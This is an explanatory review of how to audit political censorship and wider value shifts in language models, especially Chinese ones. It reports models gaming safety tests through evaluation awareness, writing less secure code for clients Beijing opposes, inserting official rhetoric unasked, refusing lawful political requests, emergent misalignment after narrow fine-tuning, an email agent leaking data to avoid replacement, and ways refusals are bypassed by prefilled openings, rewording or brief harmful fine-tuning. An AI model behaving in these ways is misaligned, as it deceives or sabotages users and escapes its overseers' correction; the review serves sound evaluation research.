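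No real event matches the restricted one perfectly. South Korea now officially honours the victims of Gwangju, so a model that defers to authority might condemn the killings out of deference. An invented country avoids this problem but may look like a test. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models' evaluation awareness (recognising that they are being tested) rose in a few months from almost none to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Evaluators can make the question look more like ordinary work, for instance by asking the model to mark a pupil's essay about the event.

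Real results can also be mixed. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues on lawful political activity, most of the Chinese models' reluctance depended on which country the request was set in. But they also refused about a quarter of the requests set in a foreign democracy. American models refused none of these, and nothing in China's content rules would explain a restriction there. The refusals could come from general caution about political organising or from a rule that is triggered too broadly.

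### Sensitive topics in other countries

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Bratislava research institute CEIAS, provides evidence for a broad trigger. It put the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and separately about Taiwan, to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and the treatment of minorities. Anthropic's Claude scored each reply from 0, for an answer that stayed on the country, to 3, for one that barely mentioned the country and sounded like Chinese official rhetoric.

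Of the 5,760 English replies about the 36 countries, 551 (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3, and these were concentrated in certain topics. On political opposition, Kimi scored 2 or 3 for 69% of the countries and DeepSeek for 19%. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised the leadership of China's Communist Party. Every model gave clean answers to questions about food, geography or education.

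The replies did not depend on a country's form of government or its relations with Beijing. If the models had been defending China's friends, their replies about Russia and Estonia should have differed. If they had been deferring to authority in general, they would have defended the government in question, but the replies mostly changed the subject to China. The behavior is best described as a content constraint triggered by topics well beyond China.

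The scoring could miss a general authoritarian lean, though. A reply that defended arrests in Egypt in neutral language, without mentioning China, would score 0 however authoritarian it was. Testing for such a lean requires questions unrelated to China. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use the F-scale, a psychological questionnaire about authoritarian tendencies, as part of such a test.

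Language mattered a great deal for three of the four models. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of replies scoring 2 or 3 was:

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

An evaluator who tested GLM-5 only in English would have concluded that it had almost no spillover. Qwen's low figures agree with an earlier investigation by the China Media Project, which CEIAS also describes. The project got Qwen3 to write out rules for its own answers. The rules called for a positive tone and a focus on achievements when discussing China, but neutrality when discussing the United States, Kenya and Belgium. A model's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but this account matches the behaviour.

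When asked about countries' policies on Taiwan, Qwen inserted China's position for 86% of them, more than any other model did. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it began by stating that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Qwen's restriction therefore covers almost every subject to do with Taiwan, even though it covers few subjects outside China.

The study ran each question once per language and sent the requests through OpenRouter, so some differences between models could come from the hosting providers. Repeating the study on downloaded weights would show how much the providers contributed.

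### The Vals AI study

Ozerov's October 2026 study for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, varied more of the conditions. Its main comparison covers 25 models: ten Chinese, eleven American, and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. The models wrote their own answers to hundreds of questions about China. Some questions asked for facts, some for opinions and some for judgements about what governments should do.

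Each model received a "pro-China lean" score between −1 and +1, with mixed answers counted as zero. A reply counted as pro-China if it agreed with an official position, described the Chinese government favourably by the standards of Western liberal democracy, or sided with government authority on a question of principle. The last criterion is broader than the other two. A model could raise its score by defending Beijing's account of one event or by favouring authority everywhere, so the overall score can't distinguish a narrow rule from a value. Scoring the questions of principle separately would help to tell them apart.

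Most recent Chinese models endorse official positions more often than they refuse, so an evaluator has to read the replies to each version of a test. But when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others. Some models from outside China also occasionally repeated Party narratives.

#### Language and stated location

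Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Waight and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction in earlier models, and solomonmg, a member of that team, reports that it holds for every current model they retested. Ozerov also found slightly more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

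The same sentence can be written in two scripts, so the gap between them suggests that a model uses the script to guess who is asking. Ozerov tested this idea with system prompts about a company's location, and the resulting shift in some models is consistent with it.

A fixed rule about Taiwan and a stable value should each produce the same answer for a firm in Shanghai as for one in Chicago. If the answer changes with the firm's location, the model may be adapting to its presumed audience, which can be a learned habit with no political purpose. Training could also have taught it to apply official rules only where they seem to be in force. An evaluator could separate these two explanations by asking about a dispute that doesn't involve China, such as Kashmir, for companies in India and Pakistan. If the model adapts to audiences in general, those answers should also differ.

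#### Answer format and agents

When Ozerov required structured yes-or-no replies, the results changed, sometimes substantially. The models also showed much more awareness of being evaluated, and reasoned about which response the questioner expected. The difference between the two Chinese scripts was much larger in a multiple-choice version. A result from one format may not hold in another, and a forced yes can overstate a stance the model would have qualified in a free answer.

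The format also matters in practice because some products use short structured outputs to sort or approve things. Jev, a model designed for such decisions, gave high probabilities to some pro-China positions. Someone using it to screen articles would see no explanation that might reveal the slant.

Ozerov asked Chinese models the political questions while they worked as coding agents in two *harnesses*, programs that let a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. The models typically refused less often and endorsed official positions less often than in chat. This suggests a restriction tied partly to the chat setting, where refusal tuning usually takes place, because a value should have carried over to the harness. But a harness also adds a long set of instructions, often in English, and those alone might shift the answers. Giving a chatbot the same instructions without the tools would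 help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of leaving the chat setting.

#### Official terms in routine work

In some everyday tasks, models inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China, although nobody had asked about its status. Users may not notice the stance in these cases. The finding shows that the stance extends to tasks other than answering questions, but it doesn't show that it extends to topics other than Taiwan. OpenAI's most recent image model also inserted such terminology. No Chinese regulator oversees that model's training, so common phrases in the training data are a likely cause, at least for that model.

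A similar slant in a model's work on a subject no rule covers would be a stronger sign of a learned value. An evaluator could have the model summarise disputes between Brazilian unions and employers, then check whether it leaves out the union's case more often than a comparison model does. The Vals AI study includes no such result.

### Code for clients that Beijing opposes

The best-known tests of incidental politics use coding tasks. A request for a login page has no political content, so the client's identity shouldn't affect how secure the page is. If it does, a political association has spread into unrelated work.

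CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a test of DeepSeek's R1. The American security company ran the full model from its weights, so DeepSeek's service filters did not apply. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a system prompt, such as one stating that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. R1 attempted each combination five times, producing 30,250 replies. An AI judge scored the security of the code. On 85 replies that a person had also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

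R1's replies contained vulnerable code 19% of the time without a trigger and 27.2% of the time when the client was an industrial control system in Tibet. Each prompt version produced only $50 \times 5 = 250$ replies, so the rates represent about 48 and 68 flawed programs. If the replies are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. With about 120 triggers to compare, roughly six would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone, and the largest measured effect would probably overstate the true one. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, because several related triggers, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, also had significant effects.

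R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes it worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then gave a one-sentence apology. The model's political refusals seem to have extended to coding tasks because the restricted name appeared in the prompt. The weaker code is harder to explain this way. A distilled version of R1 often had even larger differences in code quality, although Naseh and colleagues found almost no political censorship in DeepSeek's distilled models. The refusals and the weaker code may therefore have different causes.

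CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to link certain groups with bad things, and that this link affected its code. Another possibility is that web pages about small activist groups contain more amateur code than pages about banks, and the model imitated them. Comparisons with Kurdish or Basque groups, which are politically contested but not targets of Chinese censorship, would help tell these explanations apart.

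#### An unsuccessful replication and a wider test

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, reports several failed attempts to reproduce the effect. CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and the people repeating the experiment had no background in security. Their judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. CrowdStrike's change from 19% to 27.2% multiplies the odds of a flaw by about 1.6. The same change in odds would raise 85% to only about 90%, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss. The failed attempts show that the result depends on the tasks and the judge, but they don't refute CrowdStrike's original finding.

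*What's in America's Code?*, by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm with large government contracts, compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was told that it was coding for a US federal agency, its vulnerability score was 130% above its baseline. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, while Kimi's stayed flat. Claude did not produce more vulnerable code. Chinese rules apply to all four Chinese companies, so the differences among their models are a reason to doubt that those rules alone explain the results.

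Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If a model refuses the easy tasks for one client and the hard ones for another, the remaining programs aren't comparable. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that the model completed for both.

Booz Allen also wrote matching requests about China and Russia, such as requests for tools to detect hackers from each country. Comparing the responses is a good way to separate a rule about China from reluctance to help the US government. The firm reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version every time. But in its own chart of refusals on China-related tasks, no model's average exceeds 80%. The models may refuse requests about China more often, but the claim that they always do so isn't reliable.

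#### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, Luria (2026) describes Hirundo's experiment, in which a small Qwen3-Coder model wrote the same web service for different clients. The service let users register, log in and store a private secret. Test programs then ran and attacked each version.

Live attacks are a better measure than automated code review. The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that a standard code scanner flagged only 2 of 1,840 apps, while live attacks broke into 1,144. The scanner missed the most important flaw, in which an app checked that a user had logged in but not that the data belonged to that user.

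Hirundo reported three main gaps:

| Comparison | Apps per client | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors, exploitable apps | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral clients, leaked data | 190 and 380 | about 47% and 37% |
| US contractor and neutral clients, exploitable apps after a request for secure code | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% |

The 11-point difference between the two contractors has a 95% interval of about 1 to 21 points. The $p$-value, calculated from the published percentages, is roughly 0.02 for each of the three gaps. A strict correction for testing three gaps lowers the threshold from 0.05 to $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$, and none of them quite reaches it. The correction is conservative, and all three gaps are in the direction Hirundo expected, so the results are suggestive but not strong.

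Hirundo then edited the weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and repeated the test. The edited model's apps were exploitable 56% of the time for the American contractor and 55% for the Chinese one, according to SecurityLab. Hirundo concludes that it removed the problem along with the political alignment. But the gap shrank by 10 points, from 11 to 1, and the margin of error on that change is about 14 points, so chance could account for the improvement. The evidence of improvement is somewhat better for the Hong Kong group, whose leak rate fell from about 10 points above the neutral clients' to 4 points below.

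The edit also made the apps safer overall, which suggests that it changed how the model codes as well as its politics. An edit of similar size with no political content would have been a useful control. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that, in additional comparisons, the edited model still wrote weaker code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the remaining effect comes from the type of organisation. If so, the word "defence" may have contributed to the original gap with neutral clients. Adding French and Brazilian contractors would show whether the model treats American firms differently or only favours Chinese ones.

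The experiment covers only one small model and one hand-picked task. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, notes that Hirundo has a business interest in the result and that even the apps for the Chinese contractor failed more than half the time. A company that uses this model needs to check its code whoever the client is. By 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication.

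Hirundo says that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Deliberate sabotage would have been rather ineffective, since 30% of the American contractor's apps were secure against the attacks and most of the Chinese contractor's were not. If the gap is real, it extends beyond any rule about political speech. But it wouldn't establish a value disposition unless the same preference appeared in other work, such as worse legal or medical advice for the same clients.

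### From forced choices to a utility function

Code tests check for one side effect at a time. Another approach is to have a model choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether a single ranking explains the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They described two outcomes in each prompt, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, because a model's choices can vary.

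They then gave every outcome $o$ a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favours it. To allow for inconsistent choices, the utility is a random quantity with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is $\Phi(z)$, with

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a difference of zero gives a probability of 50%. Fitting adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

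Suppose an evaluator has a model choose between pairs of outcomes in an invented country. There are three outcomes: a court frees the leaders of a strike, a factory reopens on time, and police clear a peaceful sit-in. The fitted means are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. The model should choose freeing the leaders over reopening the factory with probability $\Phi(0.8) \approx 79\%$, reopening the factory over clearing the sit-in with probability $\Phi(1.0) \approx 84\%$, and freeing the leaders over clearing the sit-in with probability $\Phi(1.8) \approx 96\%$. If it made the first two choices at these rates but the last only 30% of the time, no set of means could fit all three results well, and its preferences would be incoherent.

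Larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The rankings therefore predict free answers to some extent, but with many exceptions.

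#### Coherence and scope

A model can make coherent choices without holding a broad value. For example, a model that always chose the outcome closest to Beijing's position would rank outcomes consistently. To test scope with utilities, the evaluator should write outcomes in matched sets, such as police clearing a sit-in in Beijing, in Oslo and in an invented capital. A narrow rule would raise the utility of only the Beijing version, while general deference to authority would raise all three compared with another model's utilities.

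Asking in both orders doesn't remove every effect of the format. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time, just as an indifferent model would. The prompt also doesn't let the model answer that two outcomes are equally good. If a model regards them as equal, slightly greater familiarity with one name could consistently decide its answer, and the fit would record this as a preference.

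Small biases of this kind can have a large effect on *exchange rates*, the best-known results from the method. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted the utility of $N$ lives in country $X$ to

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

If two countries $J$ and $K$ have the same slope $a$, their utilities are equal when

$$N_K = N_J \exp\left(\frac{b_J-b_K}{a}\right).$$

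With $a = 0.5$ and a difference of 1.15 between $b_J$ and $b_K$, one life in $J$ is worth $e^{2.3} \approx 10$ lives in $K$. If a new wording reduced the difference to 0.8, this exchange rate would fall to about 5. The value of $a$ is smaller for models that respond less to the number of lives, so a slight change in wording alters their exchange rates more. An evaluator should therefore publish the exchange rate for each wording along with the average.

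When asked directly, the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. Mazeika and colleagues take the forced choices as evidence of values that the direct answer leaves out. But the two results come from different formats, and neither format is automatically more accurate. Ozerov found that changing the format alone could change political answers substantially. A preference that appeared in forced choices, free answers and practical advice would be much better evidence of a value.

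Researchers have since applied the method to other subjects. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 education scenarios, with ten queries for each pair. Repeating the same prompt ten times reduces the effect of random sampling but not of the prompt's wording. Asking ten different wordings once each would usually be more informative for a test of scope.

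## How training on a narrow rule can change wider behaviour

Suppose a developer trains a model only to repeat the official line on Taiwan, and the model also becomes less honest about medicine or quicker to side with a head teacher against pupils. The content constraint would then have become a value disposition, and evaluators could no longer clearly separate the two. Researchers have shown since 2025 that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way, although the main experiments used subjects such as computer code, economics and arithmetic, not political restrictions.

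### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; experiment first released in February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, the user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

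The trained model's answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers asked it questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and an AI judge scored the harm in each reply. The trained model gave harmful, or *misaligned*, answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In some replies, the trained model asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

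A value disposition has to show up in situations the rule doesn't cover, and a 20-point difference on unrelated questions meets that condition. The disposition was real but uneven. Most of the trained model's answers were still normal, and the misaligned share rose when the researchers asked for replies formatted as code, which made the questions look more like the training examples.

Control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask explicitly for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a security class. That training didn't produce similar misalignment either.

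### Why the user's request mattered

The assistant wrote the same code in both versions, so the code alone can't explain the wider change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depended on the assistant's apparent intent. Slipping a security flaw into a customer's program looks malicious, while writing one for a teacher who asked for it is helpful.

The forum post *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* favours a theory of how this could work. In pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Each later training example is then evidence about which character the assistant is. For a request $x$ and a reply $y$, the odds of a malicious character $m$ against a helpful one $h$ become

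$$\frac{P(m \mid x,y)}{P(h \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x,m)}{P(y \mid x,h)} \times \frac{P(m)}{P(h)}.$$

Suppose the malicious character starts with a probability of 1%, and would answer an ordinary request with flawed code 80% of the time, while the helpful character would do so 2% of the time. One example of flawed code then raises the malicious character's probability to about 29%. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't actually perform this calculation, but the example shows how the same code can affect a model differently depending on what the user requested.

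There is some direct evidence that the character exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity, linked to misaligned answers, in a model before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

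*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to narrow fine-tuning wearing away a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also saw the effect in a base model, which had no safety training to lose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested.

The effect can also depend on small details of the training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the apparent improvement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance, though this didn't work for training on bad medical advice. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help. A developer who trains lightly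 on a restriction might therefore see no change in wider behaviour.

### Slanted economics and known falsehoods

In the closest political experiment, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with factually defensible answers that consistently leaned either right or left. The model then shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Fine-tuning on just 50 examples of diversity-focused workplace advice moved the model left by 0.15.

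Some of this may be word association rather than a change in values. The models trained on right-leaning economics also chose options such as turning right or stirring clockwise more often, about 54% of the time compared with 47% for the original model. The political shifts were much smaller in Google's Gemma-3, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the right-leaning model kept a significant shift in only 2 of 10 categories, although the left-leaning one kept it in all 10. A developer's full post-training usually contains far more ordinary data than that.

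Training on false statements can change a model's wider behaviour more than training on slanted ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. After training on mild mathematical errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst errors.

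The researchers then changed one fact about each of 12 recent events. They had the model write one set of training answers under an instruction to assert the false version, and another set after reading a coherent story in which the false version was true. They removed the instruction and the story before training. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the story-based answers caused less misalignment than training on the instructed ones, apparently because the model came to represent the false version as true. Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true fact.

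This is a reason to worry about censored models, which can often recognise that the official accounts they give are false. But the comparison is limited. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that withholding information differs from contradicting a known fact, and they leave censorship to future research.

### Refusals in the first few words

Refusal tuning can have a much more superficial effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. It opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal tuning needed to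 change little more than the opening.

To see where training had changed the model, the researchers compared the chat and base versions at each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$. They used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two models give every possible next token $v$ the same probability:

$$D_k = \sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\ln \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

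For example, suppose a reply can begin only with an apology or an answer. If the chat model gives the apology a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 20%, the divergence is about 1.34. Now suppose two tokens are possible later in the answer. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 55% and 45% and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is only 0.005. The real models followed this pattern, with large differences in the first few tokens and much smaller ones afterwards.

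Such refusals are easy to get around. Supplying the opening words of a harmful answer raised the chat models' rate of harmful continuations from near zero to over 50%. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Those models are old, and developers can now train refusals that extend further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard form of preference optimisation. Models with shallow refusals can also recognise harm later in a reply. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity can become a clearer sign that a reply is harmful as the reply gets longer.

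### How training can be both shallow and far-reaching

Shallow refusals and emergent misalignment are compatible findings because Qi and colleagues measured how far a change extends into a reply, while Betley and colleagues measured how far it extends across subjects. A model can learn to open with an apology on many subjects, or to write a long official account of a single event.

An honest assistant with a strict employer could write a brief refusal, but would be unlikely to write a long false answer that contradicts the model's own knowledge. The long answer also contains more text to learn from, so training on it changes the probabilities of many more tokens. If narrow training changes wider behaviour because of the intent its examples suggest, training on official-line answers should have a larger effect than refusal tuning. Newer Chinese models, which refuse less and endorse official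 positions more, would then be at greater risk of these wider changes than older ones.

Even training a model to deceive doesn't always change its wider behaviour. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* describes fine-tuning that made models deceive users on chosen topics but left them accurate on others.

### Anthropic's case for explaining values

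Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models is based partly on a worry that training on a narrow rule can change a model's wider behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally favour good values and judgement over strict rules. They want few fixed rules and try to explain the ones they keep. The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*.

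One example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help in conversations about emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow the rule even when it didn't serve the person, it might learn to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people, which could then affect its conversations on any topic. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to change the subject when a user asks about 1989 could learn to put avoiding trouble ahead of informing people.

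Askell and colleagues accept that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to identify. Rules make the most sense when mistakes would be very serious, so the constitution includes a few things that Claude should never do. The claim about how narrow rules generalise is Anthropic's "present understanding", and it needs experimental support.

### The case for explicit rules

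OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies more on explicit rules. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that detailed rules cover more situations and leave less open to interpretation, while values may be too vague to determine what a model does in an unfamiliar case. Published rules also help outside evaluators, who can check whether a model follows a rule about election questions much more easily than whether it shows good judgement.

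OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers, rather than apply them mechanically. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which describes a related method from outside OpenAI, reports that models learned to follow principles they hadn't seen in training, including in finance and medicine. If models can reliably follow whatever policy they receive, a developer could put a country's political rules in the system prompt instead of training them into the weights. The rules would then be less likely to change the model's other behaviour.

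*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) objects that a model can take a rule into account without being governed by it. Training penalises only the violations that graders notice, so a model that breaks a rule whenever nobody would notice can score at least as well as one that always follows it. The problem is serious, but it also applies to training on values, because graders can miss a lapse in judgement as easily as a broken rule.

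### Experiments on rules and reasons

Li and colleagues found that training on the same narrow rule can give models different values, depending on the reason given for the rule. They trained two copies of a small Llama base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the other's based them on a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American political positions.

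They also compared three sets of instructions with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations and a third added detailed subrules. In the tests, the model worked as a company's email agent and could prevent its own replacement by doing harm, such as leaking data. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions. Explanations worked better at stopping models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm:

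| Model | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar advantage in including reasons in the training data. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that more often discussed the ethical reasons reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Those replies may also have been better in other ways, so the reasons may not explain the whole difference.

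Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b five rules in three versions. One version gave no reason for the rules, one attributed them to the model's constitution, and one justified them by American interests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the models taught the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps the rates were about equal, and the reason given for the rules made little difference.

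The rules still affected how the models reasoned. Of the harmful answers from the models with rules, 92% included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The experiment is a weak test of Anthropic's argument because each version of the rules had only one training run, and national interest is an odd reason for a model to be honest. Anthropic staff also took part in all three studies, so independent comparisons would be useful.

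### Do political restrictions spread?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether training a model on political restrictions makes it less honest in general or more deferential to authority. In tests, some models have written weaker code for certain clients. This could be a wider effect of political training, but the tests didn't separate the effect of that training from other possible causes.

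Other evidence suggests that political dishonesty and general dishonesty are connected inside models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests probes built to detect other kinds of deception on answers about censored topics, without refitting them. In four Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, two of the probes flagged 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers and at most 4% of the honest ones. Casademunt and colleagues made Qwen models more truthful about censored topics by training them to be honest about unrelated ones. Neither result shows that political training reduced honesty on other topics.

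A direct test would start with a downloadable model that answers questions about China accurately. Researchers would fine-tune separate copies on different examples:

| Training examples | What the copy would help to show |
|---|---|
| Accurate answers about Chinese politics | The effect of extra training on the subject |
| Refusals to answer the same questions | Whether refusal tuning spreads |
| Official positions stated as fact | Whether training on official-line answers spreads |
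| The same positions, after users ask for the government's view | Whether apparent intent matters |
| Official positions justified by the need for order | Whether an explanation turns the rule into a value |
| Refusals to discuss gardening | Whether any unexplained restriction has the same effect |

Every copy would then answer questions unrelated to China. Researchers would measure honesty with medical and historical questions that the original model answers correctly, counting the false or evasive replies. They would measure deference to authority with questions about conflicts in invented places, between pupils and teachers or protesters and police. A test of general ability would show whether a copy had simply become worse at answering questions.

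Let $\bar e$ be a version's average rate of false or evasive replies over $n$ separate training runs. The spread from a restriction, and its standard error, are

$$\Delta = \bar e_{\text{restricted}} - \bar e_{\text{accurate}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs on the same data. If $s$ is 3 percentage points, six runs of each version give a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 4 points either side. An observed rise of 5 points would stand out from chance, but a rise of 2 points would not. Asking more questions would not remove the variation between training runs.

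The researchers should include accurate answers as short as the refusals, because answer length alone might change a model's behaviour. They should also test each copy at several points during training and repeat the experiment with realistic amounts of ordinary data mixed in. Using a second model that never learned the censored facts would show whether the behaviour spreads only when the model has to contradict what it knows. Finding no spread in a small model wouldn't rule it out in larger ones, since the insecure-code effect was strongest in the most capable models.

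## What a value audit can and cannot report

A *value audit* assesses which values or political leanings a model has. Researchers don't yet know how often training on a political restriction changes a model's wider behaviour, so an auditor can't infer a model's values from its answers on restricted topics. Even so, companies and governments may use a single published score to decide whether to buy a model. The meaning of that score depends on which tests the auditor ran, how the auditor counted refusals and how much access the developer or host allowed.

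### An order for the tests

The tests for location, knowledge, origin and scope work best in that order. The location test comes first because a service filter hides the model's own answers. If an auditor skips it, every later test may measure the filter instead of the model.

Once the auditor has a copy that runs without filters, elicitation can show whether the model knows the facts it leaves out. This may be easy even if the model refuses often. Liu, Yu and colleagues searched for rewordings that would get past refusals, and they succeeded with the great majority of the English requests that Chinese models had first refused. The models that refused most often were not the hardest to get past. These requests asked for practical help, though, so the results may differ for questions of fact.

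The origin tests compare the base model with the post-trained one and look for rules or training data that could explain the stance. They come before the scope test because it needs cases that no rule covers, which are easier to find once the auditor knows the rules. An auditor who can't get the base model can go straight to the scope test and use foreign and invented settings.

Each possible cause predicts a different set of results:

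| Cause | Copy without filters | Elicitation | Base model | Cases no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service filter | The restriction disappears | Unnecessary, because the copy already answers | No restriction | No effect, apart from accidental keyword matches |
| Refusal tuning | Refusals remain | Recovers many of the missing facts | Continues the text without refusing | Few refusals, unless the trigger is broad |
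| Trained official-line answers | The official line remains | Recovers facts that the usual answers contradict | Gives the official line less often | The stance mostly disappears |
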